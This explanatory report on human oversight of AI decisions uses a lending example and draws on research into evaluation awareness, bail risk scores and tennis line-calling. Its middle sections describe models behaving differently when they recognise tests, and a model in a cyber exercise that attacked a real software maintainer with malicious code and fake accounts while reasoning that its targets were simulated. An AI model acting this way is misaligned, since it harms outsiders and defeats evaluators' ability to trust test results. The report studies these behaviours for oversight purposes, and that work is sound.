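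The questions also arguably contained some information. They gave no technical solution, but an agent asked "is this really a limit?" can infer that someone with experience doubts it. About half of the messages phrased as questions mentioned the existing program, which was proof that a faster version was possible. By this report's definitions, some of the improvement may therefore be an informational effect of the question itself, though more of it probably came from the measurements the agents then made.

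Those measurements may also explain why the mathematics models gained so little. The models could only consult a copy of themselves, while the coding agents could run a test and get new information. A lender might therefore get more from asking an agent "which document shows this applicant's income?" than "how confident are you?", because the agent can open the file to answer the first question.

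### Asking on a copy

A lender that only wants to measure the model's confidence can avoid disturbing the decision by putting the question to a copy. The lender makes the copy as in the replay tests described earlier, but discards it after getting the answer and lets the original continue without the question. Martorell and Bianchi did this at every turn, which also let them ask 18 different questions at the same point without one affecting another.

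The method protects the decision only if the copy is kept separate from the original. An agent's copy must not be able to send emails or change records, or the question could still affect the applicant through those actions. The answer must also stay out of the original conversation. If the lender uses a low score to send the application to an officer, the score can change the outcome, but that is the purpose of collecting it. Questions meant to redirect an agent, like those in the coding project, have to go into the main conversation, where the agent doing the work will see them.

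Asking a copy of the model does not make the report accurate, because the question shifts the copy's internal state just as it would have shifted the original's, and the rating comes from that shifted state. Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe readings, taken before the questions, fell. Of the four probes, the one for the state being rated was the most closely related to the rating in only 9 of 32 combinations. The models' self-ratings also correlated with their ratings of the user almost as closely as with their ratings of "the assistant".

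Confidence scores have similar weaknesses. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports an average correlation of only 0.135 between a model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to its answer. Adding praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark before the task raised stated confidence in three models and weakened its link with that probability. Telling the models to base their scores on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

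The lender can still find out whether the scores are useful by collecting them on old applications whose correct decision it knows. Suppose the model got 100 of 1,000 such applications wrong and gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 on 950 of them, including 80 of the mistakes. If the lender sent the other 50 to an officer, the officer would have the chance to correct 20 mistakes, compared with about five in a random sample of 50. The scores would be worth collecting, but the other 80 mistakes would still get high confidence scores and never reach the officer.

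## Do AI models decide differently when they think they are watched or tested?

A lender that checks a model on old applications can learn how it will handle live ones only if the model treats both alike. The old files may contain signs of a test, or the lender's instructions may mention that someone is watching, and either could change the model's decisions. Research on the Hawthorne effect found that people react to being observed in some settings but not others.

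Studies of language models often mix three conditions that could have different effects. In the first, the model reads that a loan officer will review each decision before it takes effect. The model might reasonably propose more borderline refusals in this case, because the officer can catch mistaken ones. In the second, the model reads that the lender monitors its decisions, but nobody will step in before they take effect. In the third, the model reads no such notice but infers that the file is a test, because the applicant is named Jane Sample and earns exactly 50,000 euros. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is probably facing a test.

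Evaluation awareness could make a model decide less carefully if it infers that the applicant doesn't exist, since nobody can come to harm, or more carefully if it infers that someone is grading its conduct.

### Debates with and without an observer

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested the effect of announced monitoring in 100 debates. In each debate, four copies of GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether artificial intelligence is conscious. All four copies received the same notice, and each of the five notices appeared in 20 debates. The main measure was the ratio of different words to total words, and how much it rose between the first round and the last.

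| What the notice told the agents | Rise in word variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| Someone is monitoring and evaluating them | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An AI system is monitoring and evaluating them, with no humans | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is monitoring them | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
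| University researchers are the audience, but nobody is monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

After correction for multiple comparisons, word variety differed significantly only between the conditions with the highest and lowest figures. The most relevant difference, between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, was 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.1, and was not significant after the correction. The agents clearly wrote longer messages when they had an audience, but only by about 3 percent.

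The experiment found that the agents' style changed, but it gave them nothing to decide. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that the agents took the same philosophical positions under every notice. Monitored agents tended to use numbered points and bold headings, while unmonitored ones wrote flowing prose. The researchers based this on their own reading of the messages.

The notices also combined monitoring with testing. Those that announced monitoring described the session as a behavioural experiment that would evaluate the agents' "ethical alignment". The notice that denied monitoring described a closed sandbox, which also sounds like a test. None told the agents that a person would review their output before it took effect, so the results don't cover the condition closest to a human in the loop.

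Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report that a second run reproduced the averages for four of the notices, three of them to the first decimal place. Debates under the same notice varied so much that averages from two separate runs would usually differ by one or two points. The close match suggests that the two sets of debates may have overlapped, so the second run does little to confirm the result.

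### Turning awareness up and down

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test. They often behave more safely when they do, but this doesn't show that one causes the other, because the request itself could explain both. For example, a crude request for help with a crime clearly looks like a test and is also easy to refuse.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, directly changed models' awareness of being tested. They used steering, pushing the models' internal activity along or against a direction associated with statements about being in a test. On 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, QwQ mentioned an evaluation 22.9 percent of the time without steering. Steering lowered this to zero or raised it to 54.7 percent. Qwen3's rate was 13.0 percent without steering, and steering lowered it to zero or raised it to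 64.2 percent. Steering had a smaller effect on a third model.

These figures show that steering controlled what the models wrote about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering also changed how the models behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

Even a clear change in behaviour after steering would be hard to interpret, because the same internal direction might affect refusals directly rather than through the model's awareness of being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for individual neurons, small units in the network, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning.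 They then fixed the activity of those neurons at its average across the other sentences while the model worked.

Fixing 5,000 neurons in this way reduced the share of runs containing one of the statements from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent to at most 1.4 percent across several combinations of model and benchmark. Fixing randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

QwQ-32B, the model studied most closely, also refused fewer harmful requests after the intervention. Refusals fell even on questions where it had never mentioned a test, so the removal of such mentions can't explain the drop there. On those questions, refusals fell from 56.5 to 46.4 percent with 30,000 neurons fixed, and to 54.5 percent with the same number of random neurons fixed.

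Feng and colleagues then estimated how much each possible cause contributed to the fall in refusals. They repeated the intervention but preserved the part of each layer's output that pushed the model towards refusing. This restored 48 to 57 percent of the lost refusals, depending on how many neurons they had fixed. So about half of the fall came from neurons that directly influence refusal as well as carrying evaluation awareness.

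Removing the written statements accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of the fall, and the true share could be zero. Awareness that the model never put into words accounted for at most the remaining 39 to 47 percent, since other internal changes could have contributed. On another benchmark, fixing just 1,000 neurons made the statements much rarer but left refusals close to their usual level. For QwQ-32B, then, writing "this looks like a test" seems to have little effect on whether the model refuses.

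### Why studies of awareness and safety disagree

Donnelly and colleagues summarise several studies that seem to conflict. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention being in an evaluation often behave more safely. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models which learned during training how evaluations work may score as safer, even if they never mention one. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about evaluations changed how often models took covert actions. But when Knecht and colleagues added or removed such statements in open reasoning models, the answers changed only slightly or not at all.

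The studies disagree partly because they changed different things. Deleting a sentence about a test leaves the model's earlier internal activity intact, and the model may recognise the test again from the same request. Steering changes that activity, and Feng's results suggest that it can also suppress refusal directly. Steering should therefore have larger effects than deleting sentences, but not all of its effect comes from changing the model's awareness of the test. Teaching a model how evaluations work is a third kind of change, because the model might learn what evaluators reward without classifying any particular request as a test.

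This explanation doesn't fully explain the difference, because Schoen and colleagues edited the reasoning too, and Feng and colleagues cite Bloom's work as another case in which edited reasoning reduced refusals. The outcomes studied may account for some of the difference, since an agent that can act covertly has more ways to change its behaviour than a model answering a single question. The models also differed. A lender should not expect a single correction factor to turn a test score into a prediction for live use.

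### Awareness that a model does not mention

How often a model mentions being tested can be a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned an evaluation unprompted in 11.0 percent of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so in 2.3 percent. But when researchers asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent.

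Asking afterwards has its own weakness, because the question may prompt a suspicion that played no part in the original decision.

Researchers would like to detect from a model's internal activity whether it has recognised a test, but their readings are hard to check because nobody knows for certain when it has. To provide a check, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it treated a request as an evaluation, and not to discuss evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier internal activity, using ten probes, 22 readouts from a second method, and a third method that answers questions about internal activity in ordinary language. None predicted it reliably.

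The sign also shows which requests looked like tests to this model. It appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0 percent of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench and in none of the answers to AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks. When the instructions stated that the session was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3 percent. An exam-like format seems to have been a much stronger cue than harmful content, but this model was artificially trained to show awareness, and other models may respond to different cues.

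Another problem with probes is that their results depend on the wording of the prompts used to build them, as Noël (2026) shows in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. A probe for evaluation awareness is built by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task identical. Across four Qwen models, larger models appeared better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use with 21 of the pairs and worse with the other 15. The correlation with model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which covers the results of two published studies that disagree. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. Noël argues that a probe built from one pair of prompts can't show which model is more aware of tests, not that models are unaware of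 them.

### Replays of a security incident

The most serious evidence on how models act when they may be facing a test comes from a cybersecurity exercise that UK AISI ran in July 2026. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

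During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation. Long runs contain more text than a model can process at once, so the system periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

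Mythos 5 attacked in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. But the additions did change its answers when the researchers asked, in separate copies of the conversation, about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four additions, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An explicit prohibition changed the model's actions in most cases, whereas the facts about the maintainer had changed only its answers. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 replays. That is still worrying, although developers would normally put such an instruction in the main prompt rather than in a summary.

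Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

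If a lender questions a copy of the model, the copy might correctly answer that a refusal breaks the lending rules while the original still issues the refusal. The replays don't show whether asking Mythos 5 during the run, and leaving its answer in the conversation, would have stopped the attack.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason in models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the training rewarded finishing tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

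### Better conduct or better recognition of tests?

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to find out how common the behaviour is. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasoning of models that refrained.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
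|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it found no workable way to attack, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task.

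Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in 2 percent of its runs and, when asked afterwards, identified the exercise as such a test 45 percent of the time. The newer models might have attacked less because training improved their conduct, because they recognised the test, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the fall to better conduct.

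Excluding the runs in which a model mentioned a test wouldn't solve this. The model may have been aware of a test in some of the remaining runs without mentioning it, and the exercises that look least like tests may also differ in how tempting or easy an attack is. Training can also change a model's awareness of tests. The OLMo 3 models that Feng and colleagues examined mentioned tests about equally often after each of the first two stages of training, and much more often after a final stage that rewarded correct answers. A difference in conduct between an older and a newer model can therefore come partly from a difference in awareness, even if both face identical exercises.

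GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. In 89 percent of runs, its reasoning included a claim that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed that nobody real was there. But the attacks were outside its instructions, and in the original incident Mythos 5 had been wrong about whether anyone real was there. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

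A better comparison would give each model the same tasks in versions that differ only in how easily it can recognise them as a test. If Opus 5.5 still held back when the signs of a test were much weaker, better conduct would be the more likely explanation. If it started to attack, its earlier restraint more likely came from recognising the test.

The lender can run a simple version of this experiment on its own model. It could take 1,000 real applications and copy each one, using an obviously invented name and rounding figures in ways that don't affect whether the applicant qualifies. It would then run both versions with no notice, with a notice that the lender monitors decisions, and with a notice that an officer will review decisions before they take effect. If the model refused 300 of the real applications and 260 of the artificial-looking copies, the lender's old test files probably understated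 how often the model refuses real applicants. If only the review notice changed the number of refusals, the lender should include that notice in its tests whenever the notice is used in live work.

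## What happens when oversight is added in real institutions?

Some American courts give judges a computed risk score before they decide whether to release someone awaiting trial. Judges are free to ignore the score, so these courts' records show how officials use a machine's advice in real decisions. In most places, the score's effect is hard to isolate because courts introduced it everywhere at once or where officials chose to. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead agreed to a randomised trial, which *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses.

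The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, based on their age and criminal history. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation, either release without payment or cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official at a random half of first hearings received this recommendation, and the official at the other half did not. The interim data cover 1,891 cases (percentages calculated here from the published counts):

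| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail, when the score recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, when the score recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Officials followed the recommendation in about three quarters of the cases where they saw it, but they would have made the same decision in most of those cases without it. The score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. It made cash bail more likely in some cases and less likely in others, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

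Randomising by case meant the same officials decided both with and without the score, so differences in how strict officials are cannot explain the result. But it also risks the carry-over described earlier, because an official who has seen the score in hundreds of hearings may start to apply its logic in hearings where it isn't shown.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

In this analysis, a cash bail decision is a mistake if the person would have stayed out of trouble when released without payment. Nobody can observe this for people given cash bail. Those who cannot pay stay in jail and have no chance to miss a court date, and those who do pay may behave differently because they have money at stake. Similarly, the lender cannot observe whether the applicants it turns away would have repaid.

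Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, officials release 750 people without payment, and 150 of them are arrested again. With the score, they release 740, and 140 are arrested again. Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each would have been arrested again if officials had released everyone. Officials with the score must therefore have set cash bail for about ten more of those people. In both groups, 600 released people were not arrested again, so about the same number got bail unnecessarily. The score prevented about ten mistaken releases without increasing unnecessary bail, even though nobody knows how many mistakes either group made in total.

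In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistaken releases, unnecessary bail or the two combined. They estimated that unnecessary bail would have been considerably more common if officials had always followed the recommendation, because the formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases and officials imposed it in about 25 percent. Llama 3, a language model given the same information about each person, was also harsher than the officials.

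*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, describes larger shifts among people with a high risk of new crime. Of those rated 5 out of 6, officials released 45 percent without payment when they saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. But across the whole trial, 28 percent of people in the group with the score were involved in new criminal activity before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group. Time in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

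Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail seems to change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If the second reason is right, even much better bail decisions would barely have reduced crime, so the crime figures are weak evidence of whether officials decided well.

The trial tested the effect of giving officials a machine's advice. It had no group in which the machine decided alone, so the comparison with full automation is based on estimates.

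### When judges override the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges had used a risk score for years. It tested whether each judge did better than the algorithm would have if it had released the same share of people. This is fairer than comparing raw results, because a strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one.

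The comparison requires knowing what outcomes people detained by the judge would have had if released, as the algorithm would have done. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers estimated those outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. The results depend on that extrapolation, but several ways of doing it gave similar results.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct before trial by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The remaining 10 percent, who did better than the algorithm, seem to have made good use of facts it lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to uninformative details, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after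 a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Officials did better than the tool in Dane County, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The studies covered different tools and cities, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Dane County formula did worse largely because it recommended bail more often. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still recommend bail too often. What counts as too often depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against a missed court date or a new crime.

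Discretion can also help one group and harm another. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research from Virginia, where a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges limited the harm by often not following it. In Kentucky, judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in release grew.

Another study from Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the information behind it. Judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate, but did not change how risk was calculated. The study compared these cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation. Near the cut-off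 between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. This estimate accounts for judges who had ignored the predictions until the policy required them to look.

Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation but don't measure blame, and judges may also have learned from the policy what the state wanted. Either way, a lender should expect "12 percent risk of default" and "12 percent risk of default: refuse" to produce different decisions.

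Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had modest effects on judges at most, and that judges show little sign of relying on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations fell over time. Nearly all of this evidence is American. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that users of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8 percent of the time. They see the system's assessment before clicking to confirm or modify it. Like the high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, this figure has no control group to show how often users would have reached the same decision on their own. In Dane County, officials agreed with the score 70 percent of the time without seeing it.

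### A machine that corrects people

In professional tennis, a machine checks human decisions, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In 2006, the sport began letting players challenge a call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system review it. Umpires still call the ball first, without seeing the system's result. If that result differs from their call, the stadium sees the replay and the call is overturned.

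In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) measured how Hawk-Eye challenges changed tennis umpires' own calls. They could do this because Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge calls. They compared 109 men's singles matches without challenges to 589 with them. Where a challenge had overturned a call, they used the challenge records to work out the original, so the results describe the umpires' mistakes before any correction.

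Once calls could be challenged, the umpires called more close balls in. For balls that landed out by less than 20 millimetres, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed in by less than 20 millimetres. The total error rate for all balls within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 points, but the standard error was 0.8, so this could be chance. There is no sign that the umpires became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes.

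The rules may explain the shift. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a successful challenge usually settles the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and if it is overturned, the umpire must decide, in front of a crowd that has just seen the mistake, whether to award the point or replay it. Umpires seem to have favoured the error that is less awkward to correct.

Tournaments introduced challenges at different times, the timing was not random, and the researchers could not identify individual umpires. When they used only tournaments with matches both before and after the change, the shift was about 30 percent smaller and no longer statistically significant. Evidence from within matches supports their interpretation. After the system overturned a call, umpires' later close calls shifted away from that kind of mistake, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

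It is harder to say how much of this is reactivity. If umpires changed their calls to avoid embarrassment, that would be reactivity, because the possibility of a challenge gives them no information about where the ball landed. But umpires had been calling most very close balls out, and they may have learned from replays that they did this too often, which would be an informational effect. The anchoring on advice seen in laboratory experiments cannot explain the result, because the umpires had to make their calls before the machine did.

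A review that corrects mistakes can therefore also change which mistakes people make. Almog and colleagues calculate that the umpires' response raises the system's value by about 32 percent if both kinds of uncorrected error are equally harmful and corrections do no harm. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, the response lowers the system's value. If a lender audits only refusals, its officers might approve doubtful applications to avoid being overruled, and the lender could detect this only by checking approvals too.

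### Control makes people more willing to use an algorithm

Sometimes the main effect of oversight is that people agree to use the system. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict American pupils' mathematics test results from short profiles. Participants chose whether to get each set of predictions from a statistical model or from another person. They knew both were equally accurate on average, and the researchers had picked almost identical predictions.

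Participants who had to submit whatever prediction they received chose the model 66 percent of the time. Those who could adjust the prediction before submitting it chose the model 7 percentage points more often. They also rated their confidence in the result higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. More worryingly, people were less likely to adjust predictions with large errors than those with small ones, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary by the same researchers. When they did adjust a badly wrong prediction, they tended to change it less.

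Participants had little chance to improve on the model's predictions. They saw the same profile that the model had used and got no feedback, so they had no obvious way to recognise a pupil whose result was unusual. Reviewers elsewhere can get more information, as when a loan officer telephones an employer or a bail judge hears from a lawyer. This weakens the experiment's evidence that human review makes algorithms worse. Its evidence that control makes algorithms more attractive is stronger, but also limited, because participants chose between an algorithm and another person's advice, not between an algorithm and their own judgement.

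If oversight determines whether an organisation adopts a system, comparing the system with and without oversight misses part of the effect. Suppose a lender's officers decide 850 of 1,000 applications correctly on their own, a model would get 900 right, and the officers' corrections would reduce this to 890. With oversight, the model's results are worse by ten correct decisions, but if the officers would refuse to work with a model they could not overrule, the lender gets 40 more right than it would without oversight. Now suppose the model gets only 800 right and the officers' corrections raise this to 830. Oversight adds 30 correct decisions to the model's total, but if the lender would not have adopted the model without oversight, it gets 20 fewer right than its officers would have on their own.

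### What the law requires

Legislators have made human review a condition for using many automated systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. AI that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes, so Article 14 will cover the lender's system.

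The duty was originally due to apply to such systems in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment moved it to the December 2027 date given earlier. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, that date covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

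California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances.

Both rules rest on the assumption that a qualified person with the power to disagree will notice when the machine is wrong. Neither sets a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate alone would not show whether reviewers catch any.

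### The dispute over human review

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Of the 41 laws, policies and guidance documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. The research Green reviews suggests that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong and that their overrides usually make decisions worse.

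Green's second objection is more serious. If people cannot catch an algorithm's mistakes, requiring them to try can make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Courts in Indiana and Wisconsin, for example, allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges could decide how much weight to give them. The requirement can also let the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved the decision when the system harms someone.

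Some evidence counts against Green's argument. In Dane County, officials who disagreed with the tool spared people unnecessary bail, and the judges in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review did not simply defer to the scores. The law has also partly closed a loophole Green describes, in which an organisation adds a token human to avoid the rules on automated decisions. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But this does not show that human review generally catches errors, and the results for the 90 percent of judges whose overrides made matters worse support Green.

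A stronger reply is that accuracy is only one purpose of human review. Imai (2025), one of the researchers on the Dane County trial, said in a talk about it that "we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable". People also need to be able to contest a decision, which requires reasons, a chance to present new evidence and someone with the authority to change the outcome. None of the studies above measured this. A reviewer who doesn't improve average accuracy may still be the only person a refused applicant can tell that the system confused them with someone else.

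Green would answer that adding a human to the process does not achieve these aims by itself. A right to request a review puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may not know the right exists, and correction can be slow. If Albright is right about blame, a recommendation can also weaken accountability, because the official can blame the score while the agency blames the official who made the decision.

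The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Green would still allow both algorithms and human review. Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the plan. The two sides still disagree about whether a legal duty of review is enough without such evidence. The court studies suggest that it is not enough to ensure accuracy, since the same kind of discretion helped in one place and did harm in another.

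Accountability and contestability need their own evidence, separate from accuracy figures. A lender could record how many refused applicants ask for a review, how long they wait, and how often the reviewer changes the decision. If 50 of 1,000 refused applicants asked for a review and 15 of them got a loan after supplying a missing document, the lender's overall accuracy would barely change, even though the reviews had corrected 15 wrong decisions.
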